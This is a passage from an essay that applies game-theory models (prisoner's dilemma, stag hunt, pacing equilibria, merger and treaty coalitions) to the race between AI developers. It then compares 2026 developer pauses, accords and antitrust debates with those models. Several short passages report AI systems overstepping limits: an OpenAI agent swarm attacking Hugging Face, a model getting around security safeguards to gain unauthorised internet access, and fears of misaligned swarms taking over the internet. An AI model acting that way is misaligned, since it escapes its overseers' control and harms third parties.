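
Even if mergers are permanent, teams may hesitate to go first. Suppose two teams merge and then negotiate with the third. The pair and the outsider can each get 0.375 without a deal, so a deal gives them an extra 0.25 to divide. If they divide it equally, the outsider ends up with 0.5 and each member of the pair with 0.25. As in the game of chicken, every team would rather join last, but if they all wait, they race and get 0.167 each.

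The result also depends on how much a merger strengthens a team. Suppose a merged pair draws two capabilities and uses the better one. Solving the race again gives the pair 0.468 and the outsider 0.300. The outsider would now rather join a full merger and take an equal third than stay out, even if the pair would stay together without it. So a merger that combines its members' strengths can attract the remaining team, whereas one that only removes a competitor gives that team a reason to stay out.

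### What climate treaties suggest

Economists have had a similar debate about climate treaties. When some countries cut their emissions, the others benefit without signing, just as the outsider in the three-team example benefits when the other two merge and take more care.

In 1994, the economist Scott Barrett studied treaties that no member wants to leave, assuming that the remaining members would stay together if one did. He found that such a treaty could have many members only if full cooperation would achieve little more than no cooperation. In 1997, Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens assumed instead that if a group of countries left, the rest would each act alone. They showed that suitable payments between countries could then put full cooperation in the core, meaning that no group could do better by leaving.

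In the three-team example, the core is empty under Barrett's assumption, but the full merger is stable under Chander and Tulkens's. Barrett's assumption seems more realistic in this case because the two teams that remain after one leaves do slightly better together. Chander and Tulkens's assumption would fit better if the agreement required its members to dissolve it whenever one left.

A treaty can do something similar with a minimum-participation rule, which prevents it from taking effect until enough parties have joined. If the merger takes effect only when all three teams sign, a team that refuses can no longer benefit from a merger between the other two. It gets 0.167 instead of 0.375, so it signs. Bova and colleagues' assurance contract follows the same principle.

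The Paris climate agreement took effect only after at least 55 countries, together producing at least 55% of global emissions, had ratified it. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force because some of them haven't ratified it. A strict rule discourages holdouts, but it also lets one determined holdout stop everyone else. If one of the three teams will never merge, a rule that requires all three prevents the other two from merging and halving the risk of disaster.

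The rule must also be believable. If the third team refuses, the other two have a reason to write a new agreement without it, and a team that expects this may refuse. The rule is more believable if a new agreement would take a long time to negotiate, but that delay is dangerous if AI is advancing quickly.

### Cooperation between developers

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, consider cooperation much more limited than a merger. They argue that companies can keep competing on research while agreeing not to compete by cutting safety.

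In the three-team example, this kind of agreement is as good as a merger because the gain comes from extra care, which the teams can take whether or not they merge. If all three stay separate but take every precaution, the risk is zero and each has a one-in-three chance of winning a prize worth 1.

Askell and colleagues list five things that make a company more likely to cooperate: more trust that others will cooperate, a higher payoff when everyone cooperates (a higher R), a smaller loss from cooperating alone (a higher S), a smaller gain from cheating (a lower T), and a worse result when nobody cooperates (a lower P). The four payoff changes always make cooperating more attractive relative to cheating, but more trust can make it less attractive. Askell and colleagues note this exception for games like chicken, but it also applies to the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used at the start, where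 a player gains 2 by racing against a rival that paces and only 1 by racing against a rival that races. Building trust is therefore useful mainly after something else has reduced the temptation to cheat.

They recommend four strategies:

- correcting false beliefs, such as the belief that companies' interests conflict more than they do
- doing safety research together
- opening development to more outside scrutiny
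- rewarding high safety standards, for instance with early access to new computing hardware

They mention agreements to share the winnings only in a footnote, but such agreements would change several of the payoffs at once.

Askell and colleagues compare two industries' attempts to police themselves: Responsible Care, a programme run by American chemical companies, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice. People generally consider the nuclear institute more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the programme and impose serious penalties. If that is the reason, voluntary cooperation between AI developers would also work better with a regulator's backing.

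### Joint projects and stepping aside

A more ambitious proposal is a single international project to build AGI. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. This corresponds to the full merger in the three-team example, but with a ban on everyone else. The ban would deal with holdouts, but countries would need to enforce it much as they would enforce a pause. A share in the result would give members a reason to accept that enforcement.

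A smaller project might be easier to start but harder to defend politically. Suppose that two of the three teams are American and the third is Chinese. If the American teams merge, the risk of disaster falls from 50% to 25%. Each American team's expected payoff rises only from 0.167 to 0.1875, while the Chinese team's rises from 0.167 to 0.375. The merger makes all three teams better off, but a government that cares about relative gains might block it.

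OpenAI committed in its 2018 Charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed in the next two years.

The one-shot race shows why a laggard might want to do this. Suppose capabilities are public, enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 to stay in front, so the laggard's expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the laggard drops out, the leader can take every precaution. This raises the laggard's expected payoff to 0.5, even without a payment, and the leader's from 0.4 to 1. But the leader can take those precautions only if it is sure that the laggard won't come back. At an enmity of 1, the laggard gets nothing either way, so it would need a share of the prize to drop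 out.

It isn't clear how firm the commitment still is. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) doesn't repeat it, though he expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" before going further. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over OpenAI's restructuring, argues that OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware still require it to follow the Charter. The group has asked the company to confirm the commitment and explain how it would carry it out.

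### Sharing benefits with people outside the race

Some proposals would share the gains from AI with people and countries that aren't building it. *Democratising AI* (2023) lists several aims, including preventing a wider gap between countries that lead in AI and those that lag, softening the effects of job losses, and compensating people whose work trained the systems. O'Keefe and colleagues add that a windfall clause, unlike most taxes, can send money across borders, and that this could make countries compete for AI's benefits with less hostility.

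Benefit sharing can also reduce the number of competitors. Suppose two teams are racing with µ = 1.5 and an enmity of 1, and a third could join. If it stays out, each of the two expects 0.375. If it joins, each of the three expects 0.167. The two teams could promise it 2/9 of the prize to stay out. The AI works 75% of the time when two teams race, so the promise is worth 0.167, the same as joining, and a slightly larger share would give the third team a reason to accept. The other two would still expect about 0.29 each, far more than in a three-way race.

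Paying one potential competitor could encourage others to threaten to compete, and the two teams couldn't afford to pay 22% to each of five countries. They could limit the payments to countries with a realistic chance of building advanced AI, but that would leave out most of the people benefit sharing is meant to help. Promising to share with everyone would be fairer but would do less to discourage any particular country from joining the race.

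### Antitrust law

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition in ways that hurt customers. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a coordinated slowdown could fall under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. An existing law that protects joint research would only partly protect such an agreement.

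A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown. Amodei himself asked for a narrow waiver to cooperate on safety, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, but lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies have questioned whether even that would strengthen the largest firms.

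Officials from both parties doubt that the companies need an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse.

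These objections are stronger against some agreements than others. Sharing information about security threats resembles the cooperation that American regulators approved in a 2014 statement on cybersecurity. According to Mondaq's article, that statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements about how fast to develop AI or when to release it, which are the agreements that would end a race. Contracts that pay the loser make developers more careful by making victory less valuable, but this could also give them less reason to lower prices or improve their products.

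Askell and colleagues answer that competition helps the public only when companies bear the costs of the harm they cause. A price war hurts the companies and helps their customers, whereas a race to cut safety can hurt both. This is a good argument for allowing some agreements, but it doesn't show that companies should decide which ones. A regulator could approve each agreement, limit it to safety and set an expiry date. It could also impose the same safety standard on every developer, so the companies wouldn't need an agreement.

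### Who controls the coalition, and who checks it

A coalition of every leading developer might avoid a race and still be dangerous, because whoever controlled it would have no competitors. In the three-team example, the teams receive the whole payoff of 1, and the model leaves out anyone else their power might harm. Altman's principles favour spreading control of superintelligence widely over leaving it with a few companies, so a single project is hard to defend by those principles.

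One answer is to divide control within the project, such as by giving each member government a veto over how the project uses the AI. This protects the members from each other more than it protects outsiders. Another is for the teams to stay separate and agree only on safety. In the model, this removes the same danger without creating a monopoly.

However, separate teams are harder to verify. Suppose the three teams agree to take every precaution, but one secretly lowers its safety to about 0.76. It then wins 49% of the time instead of 33%, and its expected payoff rises from 0.333 to 0.374. The risk of disaster rises from zero to 12%. A merged project makes such cheating harder because its members work in the same place on the same system, though a member could still run a secret project elsewhere.

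Askell and colleagues recommend that companies open up gradually, so that neither side can gain much by cheating at any one step. They admit it may be unclear whether a company is keeping to an agreement, since safety is a matter of degree and companies can neglect it without meaning to.

Contracts that share the prize are easier to audit, because profits are easier to measure than how careful a company was. They also give each company its own reason to be careful. But an auditor can measure the profits only after the race, when a disaster may already have happened or the winner may be too powerful to audit. The companies would have to believe before the race that the winner would pay.

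## How the conduct of AI developers compares with the models

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said he couldn't slow down. By the end of November, he had postponed training Anthropic's next model, OpenAI had also paused training, and the leading American developers had signed a voluntary safety accord. The game-theoretic models make different predictions about such conduct.

| Situation | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Pacing equilibrium |
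|---|---|---|---|
| A developer could slow down alone, at a real cost | It doesn't | It does if it expects others to follow | It may while it is ahead, until its rival catches up |
| Developers promise restraint and nobody enforces it | They break the promise | They keep it if they trust each other | They keep it if each would soon see a breach |
| A rival speeds up | It was racing anyway | It races too | It races too, once it has lost its lead |

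The prisoner's dilemma here is the one-shot game, and the pacing equilibrium is the one in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*.

A developer may also slow down for reasons unrelated to its rivals, such as fear of lawsuits, lost customers, theft of its model or an accident that would hurt it first. That developer is in a harmony game, where holding back is its best choice whatever the others do. A pause by one developer alone is therefore not evidence of reciprocity, which means slowing down because a rival has done so or is likely to.

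### Restraint that depends on rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company in a prisoner's dilemma between equals wouldn't pause at all, and one in a stag hunt would base its decision on what it expected its rivals to do rather than on the size of its lead. The policy is closer to the models with unequal players. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. But a company that wanted fewer obligations might have adopted the same policy.

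According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the technology blog Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This was a smaller sacrifice than pausing development, because a company can keep improving a model in-house while holding back its release.

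In June, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one. According to a Fudan University summary of a report proposing this kind of pause, it had to be collective because a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind technically and commercially without making the world much safer. This is the fear of getting the sucker's payoff, which players have in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

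The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which followed in July, asked the American government to back international work on ways of pacing frontier AI. More than 1,100 employees of leading laboratories, including Amodei, signed it, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. Fudenberg and Koh put the number of signatories above 1,300 by September. Some critics asked why an industry needed Washington to stop work that it could stop itself, but in either game each company controls only its own work. The letter can't show which game the companies are in, because signing required very little of the signatories and they weren't deciding for their employers. It does suggest that many of them don't see the race as a deadlock, in which both sides prefer racing to mutual restraint.

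### Pauses after the summer's incidents

In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic had found less severe incidents of its own. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

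*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared that August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when every driver slows down and nobody may overtake. Siegler noted that the developers had no formal agreement to slow down. Companies in a pacing equilibrium wouldn't need one, but companies that had just been frightened by similar accidents would also slow down at about the same time.

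OpenAI's next pause looks more like a response to its own problems. In September, it delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model didn't reliably stay within its limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A company that can't control a product has good reason to hold it back, since it could be sued, lose customers or attract regulators.

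OpenAI later said the September pause had a "real competitive cost". The pause is hard to explain if OpenAI was in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with no private danger. Either the private danger outweighed the competitive loss or OpenAI expected its rivals to hold back too. The second explanation is doubtful. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards, so it couldn't have been rewarding them for restraint it had no way to see.

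### Offers and answers in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed three steps. The first was for every leading developer to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for others. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third was for democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Amodei therefore acted alone on the step that would slow Anthropic little and left the steps that would slow it more until others joined, as a player in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt might.

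Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", as quoted in Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. He also pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). This is the year's clearest case of one developer responding to another. Evaluators make cheating easier to spot, which helps sustain a pacing equilibrium, though they don't slow anyone down by themselves. A developer that meant to race regardless of what its rivals did would have little reason to want them. The exchange therefore fits a stag hunt or a pacing equilibrium somewhat better than a prisoner's dilemma.

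OpenAI may instead have been protecting its reputation. Refusing inspection two months after the Hugging Face attack would have looked bad, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. But the pledges worried some of the small companies that buy their models, according to Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*.

Competition for staff could also produce matching pledges. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice only to fit in. He also objects that leading a race to the top draws rivals into a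 race to superintelligence. Amodei admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the field.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, disagreed with Amodei. Three days after the essay appeared, he implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If every company has enough reason to be careful on its own, the game is harmony and nobody needs an agreement. That argument works for dangers that fall mainly on the company itself, but a company would have too little reason to hold back if a disaster would mostly hurt other people. Zuckerberg may also have had a laggard's motive, because a common slowdown makes it harder for a company to catch up.

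### Agreements that nobody enforces

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It includes provisions on internal controls and outside auditors (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. In a prisoner's dilemma, the companies would sign it and keep racing. In a stag hunt, it could help by making each company more confident that the others will cooperate. It could support a pacing equilibrium only if each company's rivals learned of the auditors' findings quickly.

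Signing the accord reveals little about what a company wants. Meta signed two weeks after Zuckerberg's dissent. Nvidia, which sells the chips that developers train on, also signed, though its chief executive, Jensen Huang, doesn't think the industry needs to slow down, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A company might sign to please the president or to head off stricter rules. A burst of new models after September doesn't show that anybody broke the accord either, because it set no limit on speed.

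The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither government promised to slow AI development, so players in any of the three games could have made this agreement. The channel would be most useful in a stag hunt where the two sides disagree about the danger, because one side's optimism is enough to start a race and news of accidents could bring their estimates closer together. The governments might equally want the channel just to stop an accident from turning into a military crisis.

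Amodei supports talks with China but also wants to keep restricting its access to advanced chips. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a wide gap between the leader and the laggard can make it safe for the leader to pause alone, but it can also keep the laggard racing at levels of danger where two equally matched states could both pause. Chip controls that widen the American lead may therefore make it easier for the United States to hold back but make China less likely to do so.

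### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. The company aimed to improve the security of its model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

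Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on an aggregator site, reports that he called the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest American rival, six weeks would use up almost half its lead. The same delay would use up only about 12% to 23% of a lead of six to twelve months over Chinese developers. Anthropic would therefore lose ground mainly to American companies, and it would lose less than the dates suggest because it was continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime.

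A one-shot prisoner's dilemma predicts no such delay, but in a pacing equilibrium a leader may wait while its rivals catch up. This equilibrium would also explain Google's conduct, because a developer that is behind keeps racing until it catches up. Freedom Bunker reports four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November, and Google's claim that the last ranked first on an index of coding agents. If Google has caught up, the equilibrium predicts that it will now slow down too.

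Anthropic's stated terms don't look reciprocal. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with Anthropic's own progress by January, and he didn't make it depend on what Google or OpenAI did. OpenAI responded the same day by proposing shared limits rather than a matching delay.

Anthropic adopted a second restriction: for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. That is about four to six times as long as Anthropic waits voluntarily, as one would expect if competition were limiting the company's caution. He might also propose a strict rule because he doubts that Congress will pass it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports his argument that self-regulation isn't enough, because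 a single company that didn't comply could endanger the public.

Amodei wanted a law that would let regulators block dangerous models, which is what a player in a prisoner's dilemma needs. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, instead proposed shared standards, saying these were needed so that cautious developers wouldn't be at "a competitive disadvantage". UA.News points out that they didn't explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the standards. In a stag hunt, standards could be enough even without penalties.

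OpenAI also promised to publish its models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Publishing these figures could help rivals see how far ahead OpenAI was. But the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare.

Self-interest could explain much of Anthropic's delay. The company would benefit from better protection for its weights even if AI posed no danger to anyone else, because competitors couldn't steal its work. The announcement also came 11 days after Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The delay didn't seem to alarm investors, since the shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, according to UA.News. But the company was also joining a major share index and received a favourable analyst's rating that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.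 The Semafor editor Reed Albergotti argues that laboratories benefit financially from slowing down, because each new model costs far more than the last.

The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original date or the new one. Its author still believes that the company delayed something, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The prospectus listed the delay as a business risk, so Anthropic at least told investors that caution might cost them money.

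### Whether people have changed their minds about the danger

Amodei gives two reasons for his change of position. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of misaligned agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet. Both reasons reflect changes in belief. He also argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but is more useful now that there is more to learn from them. This change in belief raises the value of mutual pacing (R) without any change in what he wants.

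Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still opposes stopping AI development altogether. He cites the benefits of AI, the danger of letting authoritarian states build it first and his belief that it can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. If he means this, his ranking of outcomes is fixed and only his beliefs would have to change for him to support stopping. But his statements are weak evidence of his motives, because a chief executive has obvious reasons to say that he is responding to evidence.

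Altman's statements sound more like a preference. He wrote that he loves technological acceleration "but I love people more", and OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control. Both statements express a ranking of outcomes, but neither shows that he or the company used to rank those outcomes differently. Altman also justified limits with a belief, that systems far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control.

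Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* in August that many other people had also become far more alarmed after the Hugging Face attack. He thought they were right to be, given what they had previously believed about alignment and about safety practices at the laboratories. Their increased alarm would also be a change in belief.

Roussel and colleagues cite polls and public statements as evidence that the perceived cost of uncontrolled AI is rising. (Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a moratorium and commissioned some of the polling.) They describe three results:

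- In 2023, 43% of respondents to a YouGov poll were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing humanity's extinction.
- About 60% supported the institute's call, made in March 2023, for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- In later polling by the institute, 64% of Americans thought that superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

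These polls don't show a trend, because their questions covered different things. Someone can support a six-month pause and oppose a long ban, or the reverse. The polls also can't separate beliefs from preferences, since people may say they are concerned because they think extinction is likely or because they especially dread it. The expert surveys that Roussel and colleagues use can't show whether experts have become more worried either, because one measured the average chance researchers gave to a bad outcome and another measured how many gave it at least a 10% chance.

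Public concern can change developers' material payoffs without changing what they believe or want. If voters demand stricter rules and customers avoid careless companies, racing becomes less profitable.

The public statements date back to at least May 2023, when the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their companies kept developing more powerful systems for the next three years. Concern was therefore not enough to make them slow down, which fits a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt without trust. Their conduct also fits the simpler explanation that signing the statement required little of them.

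The American government did not clearly come to see AI as more dangerous either. Trump signed the accord, but he was sceptical of calls to slow down and said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### Whether the race is mostly rhetoric

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that the idea of a race between the United States and China has taken hold in America, although China has not yet shown that it is bent on racing to superintelligence. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In August 2026, Zuckerberg wrote of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues warn that acting on this idea could provoke a race, and that the United States might lose it, end up in a war or lose control of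 AI.

Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a plan to develop superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute cited the plan as a reason not to stop. But the plan doesn't show that the Chinese government has decided to pursue superintelligence, and American companies had announced similar aims without the United States adopting a national programme.

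If Rendall and colleagues are right, the models can still describe what is happening, but the players' beliefs in them have to be different. In a stag hunt, the United States would race if it wrongly expected China to, and China would then have a reason to race too. Evidence about what China is doing could prevent this, though it wouldn't help in a prisoner's dilemma.

Their criticism applies less to the competition between companies. Siegler writes that the laboratories dislike calling it a race in public but that it plainly is one. According to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, OpenAI says it wants competition that leaves room for many successful companies, not a race with a "sole winner". But the dilemma doesn't require a single winner, because each company may still cut safety to take customers from the others even if many can succeed.

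### Whether restraint would protect the leading companies

Another criticism is that the leading developers want regulation because it would keep out competitors. Fudenberg and Koh note that Doctorow and Horowitz both made this argument in 2026. In 2025, David Sacks, then a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that regulation designed for companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and keep others out.

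UA.News reports that the critics gained another argument in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress became public. One of the company's main lobbyists then promised to revise it, particularly on whether federal rules would override state laws. In November, Amodei argued that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with regulation shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. A company interested only in protecting itself would probably have taken the opposite position on both.

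Amodei's proposals would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so most new companies would be exempt. A waiting period before developers could use a new model to help build the next one would slow the leaders most, because they have the best models. But he also wants regulators to block models that pass certain capability levels without matching safety improvements. A challenger that reached those levels might not be able to afford the safeguards Anthropic already had. He leaves the thresholds to a regulator, so nobody can yet say how many companies the rules would cover.

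The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is regulatory capture. He argues that capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, and that business loses influence when an issue becomes politically prominent, as AI has. This is a reason to expect that Congress wouldn't simply pass what Anthropic wanted. It is less reassuring about the period after the public has lost interest, when a specialist agency is setting the thresholds.

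Rules that protect the leading companies could still make the race safer. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms spend a smaller fraction of their resources on speed when the same total is divided among fewer firms. Customers might pay higher prices, and a few companies would hold more power, but the probability of disaster could fall. So Anthropic's proposals might work even if the company would profit from them.
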